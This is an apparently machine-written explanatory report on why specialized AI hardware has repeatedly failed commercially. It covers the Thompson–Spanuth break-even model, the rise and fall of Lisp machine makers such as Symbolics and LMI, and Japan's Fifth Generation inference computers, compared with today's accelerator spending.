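# Past collapses of specialized AI hardware and today's accelerator boom

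## When specialized hardware pays for itself

Specialized AI hardware runs one kind of artificial intelligence program much better than an ordinary computer does, but runs most other programs badly or not at all. Companies and governments have paid for several generations of it since about 1980. American firms sold Lisp machines, workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers then preferred. Japan's government financed computers for logical inference. Other designers wired thousands of small processors into supercomputers, and in the 1990s chipmakers sold chips for neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Most of these ventures failed. The current generation consists of accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing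 units (TPUs) are the best known, and as of December 2026 companies are spending heavily to fill data centers with accelerators.

The earlier machines all had to compete with general-purpose processors, which are chips, such as a laptop's central processing unit (CPU), that run any program reasonably well. These processors were always cheap, and for decades they improved greatly every year. Specialized hardware made sense only where its advantage was large enough, and lasted long enough, to repay the cost of designing a chip for fewer customers.

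### Why a narrow chip can be faster

Before a CPU adds two numbers, it must fetch and decode the instruction to add them. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in Communications of the ACM, this preparation uses 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as the addition itself. When a job repeats the same operation on a great many numbers, a designer can have the chip prepare the instruction once for thousands of small arithmetic units working in step. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server CPU with an Nvidia GPU. The CPU could do 28 calculations at once and the GPU 3,584, although the GPU ran at about a third of the CPU's clock speed.

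Regular data flow also helps. Designers of a CPU can't predict which data its programs will use, so they give it layers of cache, small fast memories that hold what the processor may need soon. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) estimates that these caches often consume about half of the processor's energy. In a neural network, the order of the calculations is known in advance, so software can move each number to where it is needed in time. Neural networks can also use shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. CPUs usually handle numbers 32 or 64 bits long, while a trained neural network often works well with 8 or even 4.

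Google's first TPU, in service since 2015, combined all of this. It did 65,536 multiply-and-add steps on 8-bit numbers in every clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson report that on six common tasks from Google's data centers, it ran 29 times faster than a CPU and did more than 80 times as much work for the same energy.

Many computing tasks gain nothing from specialized hardware. Thompson and Spanuth give the example of bank transactions, which arrive unpredictably and which a computer has to process in order. If it processed two $100 withdrawals from a $125 account at the same time, it might approve both.

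Claims of large speedups also deserve some suspicion, since they depend on how well the programmer used the CPU. Nvidia reported in 2017 that its GPUs ran a well-known image-recognition network more than 35 times faster than CPUs did. In 2010, Intel researchers had carefully tuned CPU programs for other tasks and found that GPUs were only about 2.5 times faster, though few programmers tune that hard. Hennessy and Patterson describe a matrix multiplication that ran over 62,000 times faster on an ordinary Intel processor after it was rewritten to suit the hardware. Such rewriting has recently become cheap. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write hundreds of solvers for a classic logic problem, each for one family of inputs. The solvers cost $37 each on average and ran about five times faster than the best general ones, without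 a new chip. Every such gain on a general-purpose processor reduces the advantage a specialized chip can offer.

### What the speed costs

Chip designers separate recurring costs, such as the silicon and packaging for each unit, from the one-time costs of each design. One-time costs include engineers' work, design software, test hardware, and the masks a factory uses to print the circuits. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on designing custom chips, gives the standard formula, in which the cost of a unit is its recurring cost plus the one-time cost divided by the number of units. Intel sold roughly 400 million processors in 2015, so one-time costs added little to the cost of each. For a chip with 20,000 buyers, the one-time cost per unit can be much larger than the recurring cost.

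Sources disagree about the size of the one-time cost. Thompson and Spanuth put it at about $80 million in 2018 for a chip on the newest manufacturing process and about $30 million for one on an older process. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated $725 million for a fairly large chip on the more recent 2nm process, according to Tom's Hardware (*Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering doubted the same firm's 2018 estimate of $542 million for an earlier process, because at that cost only two or three such chips would have reached production. The doubt seems fair, and $725 million is probably best treated as an upper limit for an ambitious design.

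AI may be lowering the cost of developing a chip. About $468 million of the $725 million goes to software and verification, which coding agents can help with. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the two companies developed OpenAI's first chip in nine months, compared with 15 for Google's first TPU. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reported that AI-assisted design had cut the usual development time in half. Even so, Green and colleagues contrast the few dollars that a specialized program now costs with the extreme expense of a new chip.

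A specialized chip also carries a risk that doesn't appear in a budget, because nobody can change its circuits after manufacture. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that the most specialized chips may become obsolete when researchers change the structure of their models, and says the prospects of such chips depend on stable workloads and high volume. Customers also have to rewrite their programs. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a specialized processor called Cell, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006. The line ended three years later, in part because programmers found Cell so difficult to program.

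### The break-even model

Thompson and Spanuth turned this trade-off into a formula. They published the final version of their paper, under the same title, in Communications of the ACM in 2021.

Suppose a buyer has the money for one specialized chip. The same money would pay for a series of general-purpose chips, one after another, each better than the last. The specialized chip starts far ahead and stays where it is, while the general-purpose chips start behind and gain every year. Thompson and Spanuth compare the total work that the buyer gets either way. The specialized chip wins when

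Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

Here Ps is the performance of the specialized chip and Pu that of the general-purpose chip on sale at the start, so the left side is the speedup. The letter e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The rate r measures how fast general-purpose chips improve in price-performance, the amount of computing that a dollar buys. If price-performance rises by a fraction λ each year, then r = ln(1 + λ). T is the number of years for which the price of one specialized chip would have kept the buyer supplied with general-purpose ones. The right side is the average performance of the general-purpose chips over those T years, as a multiple of their starting performance, and the specialized chip's speedup has to exceed it.

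T follows from the prices. If the buyer keeps each general-purpose chip for m years, T is m times the ratio of the two prices. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both sellers charge the same percentage markup and that both chips cost the same amount, c, to manufacture. Intel's accounts suggested that fixed costs added about as much again to each general-purpose chip, which brings its cost to 2c. The specialized chip costs c plus its share of a fixed design cost F, spread over N units. Hence

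T = m × (c + F/N) / (2c) = (m/2) × (1 + F/(cN))

The inputs are a design cost of F = $30 million, a manufacturing cost of c = $50 per specialized chip and a life of m = 4 years per general-purpose chip. If the specialized chip sells 83,000 units, each one costs $411 ($361 for design and $50 for manufacturing), compared with $100 for a general-purpose chip. The same money therefore buys about 4.1 general-purpose chips, which last 16.5 years when used one after another. From 2000 to 2004, general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year on the official US price index. At that pace, the chip on sale at the end of the 16.5 years is over 600 times as fast as the first one. The average speed over the whole period is about 98 times that of the first chip, and the specialized chip has to match that average to break even.

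Now let the improvement be 8% a year, the official figure for 2008 to 2013. Over the same 16.5 years the general-purpose chip becomes only about 3.5 times faster, the average is about twice the starting level, and a specialized chip with twice the speed is good enough. The volumes that Thompson and Spanuth obtain for three speedups are these:

| Speedup over the general-purpose chip | Units needed at 48% yearly improvement | Units needed at 8% yearly improvement |
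|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

At a volume of a million units, the specialized chip costs $80, less than the general-purpose chip, and is twice as fast on the day of purchase. But if general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, the specialized chip only breaks even.

All the volumes in the table rise in proportion to the design cost. If the design cost were $725 million instead of $30 million and the other inputs stayed the same, the 81,000 units in the last row would become about 2 million. The other inputs would change too, since a large accelerator costs far more than $50 to make and each unit can cover a larger share of the design cost.

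Thompson and Spanuth then add the cost of rewriting programs, at $11 per line of code, assuming that a programmer finishes five lines an hour. A program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, which hardly matters. Microsoft Office, at some 45 million lines, would add about $500 million and multiply the volume needed nearly eighteenfold. Rewriting costs also discourage customers from leaving specialized hardware. A customer who has paid to move a program onto a specialized chip would have to pay again to move it off, and will put up with a somewhat worse chip to avoid that.

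### How fast the ordinary chip improves

Everything in the table depends on how much general-purpose chips improve each year. For a long time that improvement financed itself, because better processors brought in more buyers, whose money funded better processors. Household motors did not improve as quickly. Around 1917, Hamilton Beach sold an $11.50 electric motor that a family could attach to its sewing machine and other appliances in turn. But motors gained too little power per dollar for one design to suit every use, so manufacturers ended up building a different motor into each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth argue that computing avoided a similar split into specialized products only because general-purpose chips improved so quickly.

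That pace has slowed. Hennessy and Patterson show that general-purpose processors got 52% faster each year on a standard test through the late 1980s and the 1990s, then 23%, then 12%, and finally 3%. Much of the early growth came from shrinking transistors, which used less power and so could switch faster without overheating. That benefit faded between about 2007 and 2012. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, but many programs contain steps that must wait for one another, which extra processors can't speed up.

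Price-performance is harder to measure than speed, and the 8% in the model has serious critics. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the official index went wrong when Intel stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. The index tracks each chip's price over time, so if an old chip keeps its price while a better one is released at the same price, buyers get more computing per dollar but the index barely moves. In an earlier version (2015), which covers the same years as the model, they find that prices fell by 43% a year, compared with 8% in the official figures. With 43% in the formula, a chip with twice the speed would need about 790,000 buyers instead of 81,000, and the case for specialization would have hardly improved.

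In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) examined the same question with his own index of Intel prices and with data on memory chips and on custom chips from contract manufacturers. He found a marked slowdown in all of them, and thinks Byrne and colleagues most likely found otherwise because they left out variables. His evidence is broader and fits the slower gains in speed that both sides accept, so the slowdown looks real even if 8% is too low. The dispute hardly matters for the ventures of the 1980s and 1990s, because every index that Byrne and colleagues present shows prices falling fast until 2004. Thompson and Spanuth may even understate how hard those years were for specialized chips, because they treat the yearly fall in price as the gain in performance, although a 48% fall in price lets a dollar buy 92% more.

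### Where the model stops

Some values of T are absurd if taken literally. At 15,000 units, a specialized chip costs as much as 20 general-purpose ones, and the formula implies that its owner runs it for 82 years. The low volumes in the table are better evidence of how much the threshold fell than of its exact level.

The formula also measures time from the day of purchase, although designers start work much earlier. General-purpose chips that improve by 48% a year become 1.6 times as fast during a 15-month project. A design that promised double their speed at the start of the project would be only about a fifth faster than them when it reached the market.

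Two further limits matter more for a comparison with the present. First, the model compares a specialized chip with a general-purpose one. A company buying accelerators in December 2026 rarely considers CPUs instead; it is choosing between this accelerator, another maker's, and the one due next year. The slowing of CPU improvement protects accelerators as a class from the outcome in the 48% column, but it doesn't protect a particular accelerator from its successor.

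The model also treats demand, N, as known, but a real company commits its $30 million before it learns N. Google was unusually well placed to estimate demand because it was its own customer, while most chipmakers have to guess what outside customers will buy. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers, and it designed the TPU with that demand in mind. Thompson and Spanuth interviewed large, computing-centered companies and found them very unsure whether a redesign would work, let alone how much they would gain from it.

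### Three ways to lose the bet

Commoditization happens when a product becomes interchangeable with cheaper rivals, so its maker can no longer charge extra for it. A high λ commoditizes specialized hardware, but any premium product can be commoditized. From the mid-1980s, several companies sold workstations with processors of a new, simplified design called RISC, and these remained the fastest microprocessors for 15 years. Intel and AMD closed the gap by putting teams of 500 designers to work on ordinary PC chips. They could also charge less because PCs sold in such large numbers. By 2000, PC chips dominated desktop computers and small servers, as Hennessy and Patterson recount.

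The PC's second advantage in that contest was that it had far more programs. Software lock-in keeps customers with one hardware maker because moving their programs and skills to another is costly. It protects established makers, as the programming system CUDA does for Nvidia today, and a newcomer may lose even with a better chip. Coding agents could weaken this lock-in. The Next Web reported in 2026 that a start-up's agents had rebuilt CUDA-like software for another company's chip in about 10 hours, though customers' own code still made switching slow and costly.

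A demand shock is a sudden fall in what buyers will or can spend, whatever the quality of the product. A recession or a cancelled government program can cause one. In the table, at 48% yearly improvement, a maker whose chip is 10 times faster than its rival breaks even at 167,000 units. If half the buyers disappear, the chip would have to be about 100 times faster than its rival to break even, and engineers can't make up that difference.

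Any of these can turn a sound design into a collapse. In this report, a company's hardware has collapsed when too few customers bought it to repay the investment, and the maker closed, dropped the product, or sold itself for less than its backers had put in. A government project has collapsed when its machines had no lasting users after the public money ended. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as a collapse, nor does retiring a chip that earned back its cost before something better replaced it.

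## Lisp machines, 1980 to 1993

In 1986, four American companies had 92% of a $200 million market for Lisp machines. By early 1993, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. had gone bankrupt, and the other two, Texas Instruments and Xerox, had abandoned the product. General-purpose computers had become good enough at running Lisp, and few people had ever needed to run it.

The design came from the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers shared a PDP-10, a large computer from Digital Equipment Corporation. Their Lisp programs had outgrown its 18-bit addresses, which limited each program to 262,144 words of memory, a little over a megabyte. The PDP-10 also divided its time among users on the assumption that most were idle at any moment, which stopped being true once programmers wanted the computer to check their work as they typed. In 1974 Richard Greenblatt,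 Jack Holloway and Thomas Knight started work on a machine that would serve one person at a time.

### What the machine could do

In an ordinary computer's memory, a number and the address of a list look the same, since both are strings of bits. Most programming languages therefore require the programmer to declare in advance what each variable will hold. Lisp doesn't require this, and a Lisp list can mix numbers, words and further lists, and can grow while the program runs. On an ordinary machine, a Lisp program had to either run extra instructions to check the types of values before an operation such as addition, or skip the check.

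*Implementation of a List Processing Machine* (Knight, 1979) describes how MIT's machine stored each item's type with its data. Each 32-bit word used 24 bits for a number or an address and five for a tag giving its type. An add instruction could read the tags of both items and report an error if one of them was a list. The 24-bit addresses also reached 64 times as many words as the PDP-10's. An item in a list normally needs two words, one for itself and one for the address of the next item. Two more bits in each word could indicate that the next item was in the following word, so a list of four items filled four words instead of eight.

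Tags also helped with garbage collection, which reclaims the memory that Lisp programs constantly fill with data and then abandon. Older systems halted the program to do this, sometimes noticeably. Knight's machine used a newer method from the computer scientist Henry Baker, which moved data to a new area a little at a time while the program kept running. Because the program might follow an address to a place its data had already left, the hardware checked which area of memory each newly fetched address pointed to. If an item had moved, a special tag in its old place gave its new location, and the machine corrected the address for next time.

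Knight also made the instructions shorter. His example, a small function that computes factorials, took 10 instructions of 16 bits each on his machine, or 160 bits in all. On the PDP-10 it took 16 instructions of 36 bits each, or 576 bits. More of the saving came from using shorter instructions than from using fewer. Smaller programs left more room in memory and needed fewer slow transfers from disk. The comparison covers only one tiny function, and it measures size, not speed.

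The circuits had little to do with Lisp. The same laboratory's *LISP Machine Progress Report* (1977) calls the processor of the first version "a very unspecialized machine". Its microcode, changeable low-level software that defines a processor's instructions, turned it into a Lisp machine. Symbolics later moved more of the work into hardware. But much of the advantage came from software from the start, so a rival with a fast enough ordinary processor could hope to imitate it.

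Everything above the microcode, from the operating system to the editor, was written in Lisp. A programmer could stop a failing program, rewrite the faulty function and resume the program from the same point. The machine had windows, a mouse and a sharp graphical screen when most terminals showed only text. *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 case study by the MIT students Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, draws on an interview with Russell Noftsker, the company's longtime chief executive, who thought a Lisp programmer was ten times as productive on a Symbolics machine as on the alternatives. That is a seller's estimate, but former users' affection for the machines suggests that the gain was real.

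### Four makers and one small market

By 1980 MIT had built about 30 Lisp machines for its own use, and other laboratories were asking for them. Greenblatt wanted to start a company without outside investors and run it himself. His colleagues doubted that he could, according to Dan Weinreb's *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. Weinreb and others founded Symbolics instead, with venture capital, and Greenblatt went ahead with Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI).

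*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis that draws on more than twenty industry interviews, reports that LMI sold only about a dozen machines in its first year, at $100,000 each. By the end of 1983 it had sold 23, all built by hand. Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company that year, grew tired of its manufacturing problems, and licensed the design to make its own machine, the Explorer. Xerox had developed Lisp machines separately in its own laboratories and sold them at the cheap end of the market. Its two 1985 models cost $9,995 and $15,865.

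Symbolics had the best machines, and by 1984 it was selling them faster than it could make them properly. At one point it shipped a new model that did not yet work, so that it could book the sales, and repaired the machines afterwards. It sold shares to the public that November. Phillips gives the following shares for 1986:

| Maker | Share of the market in 1986 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 58% | Filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 1993 |
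| Lisp Machines Inc. | 13% | Filed for bankruptcy on April 1, 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | 12% | Dropped the Explorer early in 1991 |
| Xerox | 9% | Moved its Lisp business into a new company in 1988 and closed that company in 1989 |
| Others | 8% | |

The $200 million total looks about right, since Symbolics' 58% share would be $116 million, close to its revenue of $114 million in fiscal 1986. Another estimate put the whole market at $85 million in 1985, but the two may not count the same things, so the apparent growth is doubtful. A single customer could matter a great deal. In 1985 Texas Instruments won a three-year, $42 million order for Explorers from Sperry, another computer company. The order was worth about half of that year's estimated market.

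LMI failed first. Its investors had put in $40 million, but its 1984 sales were only $10 million and it hadn't made a profit since 1980. Graylin and colleagues report that Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Revenue from services, such as training and consulting, rose from $12.6 million to $21.6 million and then $25.5 million over the same years, which offset little more than a quarter of the fall in product revenue. *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988) reprints a May 1988 news article that reported six straight quarterly losses, with over $25 million lost in fiscal 1987.

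Revenue fell partly because prices fell. According to Phillips, the price of a Symbolics machine dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987, an average of 19% a year. Product revenue also fell by 19% in fiscal 1987, so the company may have sold about as many machines as the year before. Revenue fell by another 32% in fiscal 1988, and lower prices are unlikely to explain all of that.

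### Good enough for most purposes

Weinreb blames several changes that came within a few years of each other. Sun and Apollo, two young companies, began to sell workstations that used other companies' general-purpose processors. These workstation makers benefited whenever Motorola or Intel made a faster chip, while Symbolics had to pay for its own designs. New compilers, which translate Lisp into a processor's instructions, made Lisp run well on the workstations. Weinreb concedes that the result was "good enough for most purposes", though he thinks Symbolics' own Lisp was still better. The workstations also ran Unix, an operating system common to many makers, and programmers elsewhere were writing far more software for it than Symbolics could write alone.

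Weinreb left Symbolics in 1988 to start a company that made databases for C++, a mainstream programming language. He describes colleagues who kept believing that Lisp hardware was superior as this became less true, and who treated doubters as outsiders. As an insider, he has reason to prefer blaming changes in the world over blaming his own product. But he admits much that reflects badly on Symbolics, and people who did not work there give much the same account of the hardware.

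The programmer Paul Graham goes further than Weinreb in a comment reproduced in lemonodor's blog post *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007). Lucid, a software company that opened in 1984, sold a version of Lisp for Suns and other ordinary workstations. Graham recalls that it ran as fast on a Sun as Symbolics' Lisp did on a Symbolics machine, but he says he switched mainly because the Lisp machines were needlessly complicated, with manuals that filled a shelf. The article that Horton reprinted still rated the best Lisp machines faster than workstations in 1988. Perhaps the two accounts refer to different models, but on either account the Lisp machines' lead had become small.

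Lisp machines' advantage over general-purpose workstations probably disappeared, or nearly so, in the mid-1980s. Graylin and colleagues think Sun workstations could not do the same work before then, and 1983 seems too early because the Lisp software company Lucid did not yet exist. By 1988, Symbolics' 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could also run many other programs.

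### How fast a Lisp machine had to be

Thompson and Spanuth's break-even formula gives a rough estimate of how much faster than its rivals a Symbolics machine had to be. Knight, a co-founder of Symbolics, told Phillips that its machines cost about twice as much as a competing Sun. If a buyer keeps each workstation for m = 4 years, one Lisp machine costs as much as T = 8 years of workstations. At the rates of improvement Thompson and Spanuth used, the Lisp machine has to start about 7 times faster to break even if workstations improve by 48% a year, but only 1.4 times faster if they improve by 8%.

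Neither rate comes from the 1980s. The economists Berndt and Griliches found that the price of microcomputers, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by about 28% a year from 1982 to 1988, so a dollar bought about 39% more computing each year. Their data cover whole personal computers, not just chips, but don't include workstations. *Fundamentals of Computer Design*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, gives growth rates for processor speed of 35% a year before the mid-1980s and 58% after. The last column below replaces Knight's price ratio with 2.6, the ratio of the price of the cheapest Symbolics 3600 to that of the cheapest suitable Sun in 1988.

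| Yearly improvement of ordinary machines | Source of the rate | Speedup needed at 2 times the price | Speedup needed at 2.6 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Processors, 2008 to 2013 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 35% | Processor speed before the mid-1980s | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 39% | Personal computers, 1982 to 1988 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| 48% | Processors, 2000 to 2004 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| 58% | Processor speed after the mid-1980s | 10.3 | 23.3 |

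Several inputs are guesses. Thompson and Spanuth assumed the four-year life for much later computers, and the factor of two is one founder's recollection. If buyers replaced their workstations every three years, the 4.9 in the table would fall to 3.1. But no reasonable choice of inputs brings the requirement for the 1980s near the 1.4 in the first row.

Symbolics had no such lead by 1988. Noftsker said that sending a message from one part of a program to another took 3.5 microseconds on a Symbolics 3600 and 1,000 on a conventional computer. But programs do much more than send messages, and Noftsker admitted that a well-written database would run faster on a VAX, Digital's general-purpose minicomputer.

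The formula fits a buyer in 1981 badly, because there was no Sun workstation to buy yet. Weinreb recalls fifteen researchers at MIT sharing a computer with two megabytes of memory. A Lisp program too big for the PDP-10's address space could not run on it at all unless somebody rewrote much of Lisp itself, so a laboratory that paid $100,000 for a Lisp machine that year was not making a mistake.

The formula also counts only computing, though much of the value of Symbolics' machines was in saving programmers time. In 1988 its cheapest machine cost $22,000 more than the Sun, or $5,500 a year over four years. If a programmer cost an employer $50,000 a year (an assumed round figure), the Lisp machine had to make that programmer only 11% more productive to justify the extra cost. The purchase would make sense even if Noftsker's tenfold gain was greatly exaggerated. But this argument applies only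 to people who write programs, since a bank or factory that ran a finished program got no benefit from the excellent debugging tools.

Lisp hardware was improving too. In March 1988 Texas Instruments announced the microExplorer, a Macintosh II with a Lisp processor board. According to the article that Horton reprinted, it had two and a half times the performance of the $40,000 Explorer of 1984 and was priced at $15,000 to $25,000. Computing per dollar had therefore risen by a factor of four to nearly seven in about four years. That is roughly 40% to 60% a year, as fast as ordinary machines were improving. According to the same article, the microExplorer also ran Lisp better than general-purpose workstations at a similar price.

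Texas Instruments' specialized Lisp processor was still worth buying on price-performance alone once Apple supplied the rest of the computer. Yet the company dropped the Explorer line within three years. Its marketing manager said the industry as a whole had not adopted Lisp hardware, which suggests that the line failed as much from a lack of customers as from competition from faster chips.

### Too few customers

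Symbolics' engineers were the first users of their own machines, and they designed for people like themselves, adding the features they wanted. Weinreb says that the company understood the limits of this market. It sold well to universities and research laboratories, where people wrote Lisp programs, and it hoped that software companies would write applications for Symbolics machines and sell the two together. Only ICAD ever made a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics machines, a program that helped engineers with design. The other companies wanted their software to run on the computers customers already had, alongside the customers' other programs.

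The market for Lisp machines stayed small and became saturated. Industry analyst Harvey Newquist estimated that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines worldwide in 1988, and suggested that there might be fewer experienced Lisp programmers than that. Weinreb calls this hyperbole, but Phillips agrees that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. The revenue figures fit her account. Service income doubled between fiscal 1986 and 1988 while machine sales nearly halved, as one would expect if customers kept their machines, paid for help with them, and saw no need for more.

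Low volume also made each machine expensive. Phillips estimates that Symbolics built between 1,000 and 2,000 of its main machines, the 3600 type, and raised over $70 million in venture funding. Spread over 2,000 machines, that funding comes to $35,000 each, two and a half times the price of the Sun. The comparison is rough, because the funding also paid for offices and losses, and sales revenue also paid for research. But even spread over 4,000 machines, the funding per machine would be more than the price of a Sun.

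DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had been paying for part of the demand. Graylin and colleagues link Symbolics' rise and fall to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, the plan to shoot down missiles from space. Contractors bought Lisp machines to develop software for it and didn't have to show that the purchases were cost-effective. Weinreb doubts that Star Wars paid for many machines, but agrees that DARPA research grants did, and that cuts in the late 1980s hurt badly. He is probably right about the source of the money, because Graylin and colleagues attribute the drop in sales partly to the end of Star Wars, but that program continued until 1993. Neither account gives the share of Symbolics' sales that depended on defense money, so the size of this demand shock is unknown.

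Most of the excitement in the commercial market was about expert systems, programs that apply a large set of if-then rules collected by programmers from human specialists. Many early ones were written in Lisp, and some worked very well. American Express used one on Symbolics machines to help its staff spot fraudulent charges, and Weinreb cites a yearly return on the investment of 45% to 67%. But the academics and companies promoting expert systems promised much more, even that they would replace doctors within ten years. Companies bought Lisp machines without knowing what to do with them. Thomas Martin, who directed the AI program at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, said in 1988 that sellers had vastly underestimated the training the machines required.

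Weinreb dates the backlash against expert systems to about 1988, too late to have started the trouble at Symbolics, whose six quarters of losses began in 1986. The backlash could well have deepened the slump, as the cuts at DARPA did. But a better reputation for expert systems would not necessarily have saved the hardware, because businesses that still wanted such programs could run them without a Lisp machine. Trilogy, which Stanford students founded in 1990, used similar methods in software that helped sales staff put together orders, and its customers included Hewlett-Packard and Boeing. Phillips notes that Trilogy wrote its products in C++ from the beginning, for ordinary computers.

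### Bad management

Former Symbolics employees and people who have studied the company agree that it was badly run. It spent twice the industry average on research and development in 1987, and its researchers largely chose their own projects. They developed their own monitors because no supplier's were good enough, and then window systems to show off on them. The 3600 came out about a year late and its successor about two years late. In 1986 the company signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles, expecting growth that never came, and then couldn't find subtenants. Noftsker and his president, Brian Sear, fought over strategy until both left in early 1988.

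Sear and Noftsker quarrelled over software, among other things. Sear wanted to sell it separately from the machines, while Noftsker preferred to concentrate on expensive hardware. Graylin and colleagues say that many potential customers between 1986 and 1988 wanted only the software, and that Symbolics did not switch completely to selling it until 1993, the year it went bankrupt. They consider this the company's great missed chance. The investors on its board also deserve some of the blame, because they saved money by cancelling a project with Intel that would have let customers run finished Lisp programs on cheap computers.

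Selling Lisp for standard workstations might have helped Symbolics survive, but hardly as a business of the same size. Lucid took the approach Symbolics refused, and it also went bankrupt, in 1994, after shifting most of its attention from Lisp to C++. Symbolics would also have had to give up the high margins on its machines. David Moon, one of its founders, remembers that in the early years the computer industry had gross margins of 80%, and a company could do very well selling 3,000 machines a year.

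Mismanagement can't be the main cause of the collapse, because three other makers failed at the same time under different managers. Texas Instruments could afford to lose money on Lisp machines for years, and it undercut the smaller companies. Xerox sold cheap models from the start, but neither company found a lasting market. Knight told Phillips that Symbolics never had better than mediocre management, but that it would probably have struggled even with good managers. The leases and late products used up the cash that might have funded a smaller company. The basic problem was that Symbolics needed several thousand new customers a year willing to pay a large premium, and after about 1986 very few would, because they could buy a Sun with a good Lisp compiler instead.

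### What survived

Lisp outlasted the machines. The British company Harlequin took over Lucid's product and was still selling Lisp tools at the end of the 1990s. Years after leaving Symbolics, Weinreb joined ITA Software, where he worked on an airline reservation system and still wished he had a Lisp machine to write it on. The system's core was in Common Lisp, the standard dialect he had helped design.

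In 1986, a group of LMI employees who had written PICON, an expert system for controlling industrial processes, left to found Gensym and develop such software. Phillips reported that Gensym had over 250 employees and yearly revenue of $35 million in 1999, more than three times LMI's 1984 revenue.

Automatic garbage collection spread more widely, becoming normal in mainstream languages such as Java and C#, and Weinreb gives Lisp much of the credit. One link was Patrick Dussud, the leading Lisp expert at Texas Instruments, who later directed the Microsoft technology on which C# programs run. These languages do in software, on general-purpose processors, what Knight's machine did with tags and special lookups. Lisp itself deserves more of the credit than Lisp machines do, since it had garbage collection long before anyone built hardware for it.

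Symbolics' operating system also survived in an emulator, a program that makes one processor imitate another. By 1999 it ran on Digital's Alpha, a general-purpose processor, about as fast as on Symbolics' own fastest chips.

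## Parallel supercomputers and Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1994

Defense money paid for part of the Lisp machine boom, and governments were the main customers in two other ventures of the same period. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. Parallel computers divide one program among many processors. In the United States, DARPA responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing program. With DARPA's help, the Massachusetts start-up Thinking Machines became the leading maker of parallel supercomputers by 1990. By the end of 1994, Thinking Machines was bankrupt and MITI's project was about to close. Parallel computing continued after both ended, mostly on ordinary microprocessors.

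### A computer for logical inference

Japan's computer makers lent researchers to a new institute, ICOT, which ran the Fifth Generation project. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the central job of future computers would be to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. ICOT therefore based the project on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules instead of a list of steps. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, and the rule is that a parent's mother is a grandmother. The computer can then work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. A hard problem has many possible chains of these logical inferences, and ICOT wanted hundreds of processors to follow them at once.

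ICOT's first machines had one processor each. By 1992 it had five designs for parallel inference machines, including one with 512 processors and one with 256, and had reached about 150 million inferences a second, roughly what the planners had aimed for. ICOT reports that its theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. That is a good speedup for such a search, because nobody can predict which branches will be long and the software has to keep moving work to idle processors. Researchers later used the prover to settle some open problems in algebra.

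Hardly anyone outside the project could use any of this, because ICOT had written its major programs in its own logic language, KL1, and they ran only on the inference machines. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes how ICOT spent the project's last two years moving its software off its own hardware. A new system, KLIC, translated KL1 programs into C, a common programming language, so that they would run on ordinary Unix computers.

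By 1993, commercial processors running KLIC were also faster than the ones ICOT's partners had designed for this language. KLIC did 2 million inferences a second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a Digital computer, each with a single processor. If the inference machines' 150 million came from 512 processors, each did about 300,000; if it came from 256, each did about 600,000. Digital's processor was therefore roughly 6 to 13 times as fast. About 40 of them would have equaled the whole parallel machine, if they had lost no time communicating.

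Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The money ran down quickly at the end, as Uchida's figures show:

| Fiscal year (from April) | Budget | ICOT researchers | Staff at partner companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | ¥7.2 billion | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | ¥3.6 billion | 60 | 200 |
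| 1993 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | ¥1.3 billion | 40 | 50 |

The computer makers did not replace the public money with their own. A committee that MITI set up to assess the project rated the research highly but concluded that the results were too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years. The earlier authors whom Phillips surveys blame inflated expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of laboratory in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. Those problems may have been real, but solving them would still have left the project with slower processors than Digital's.

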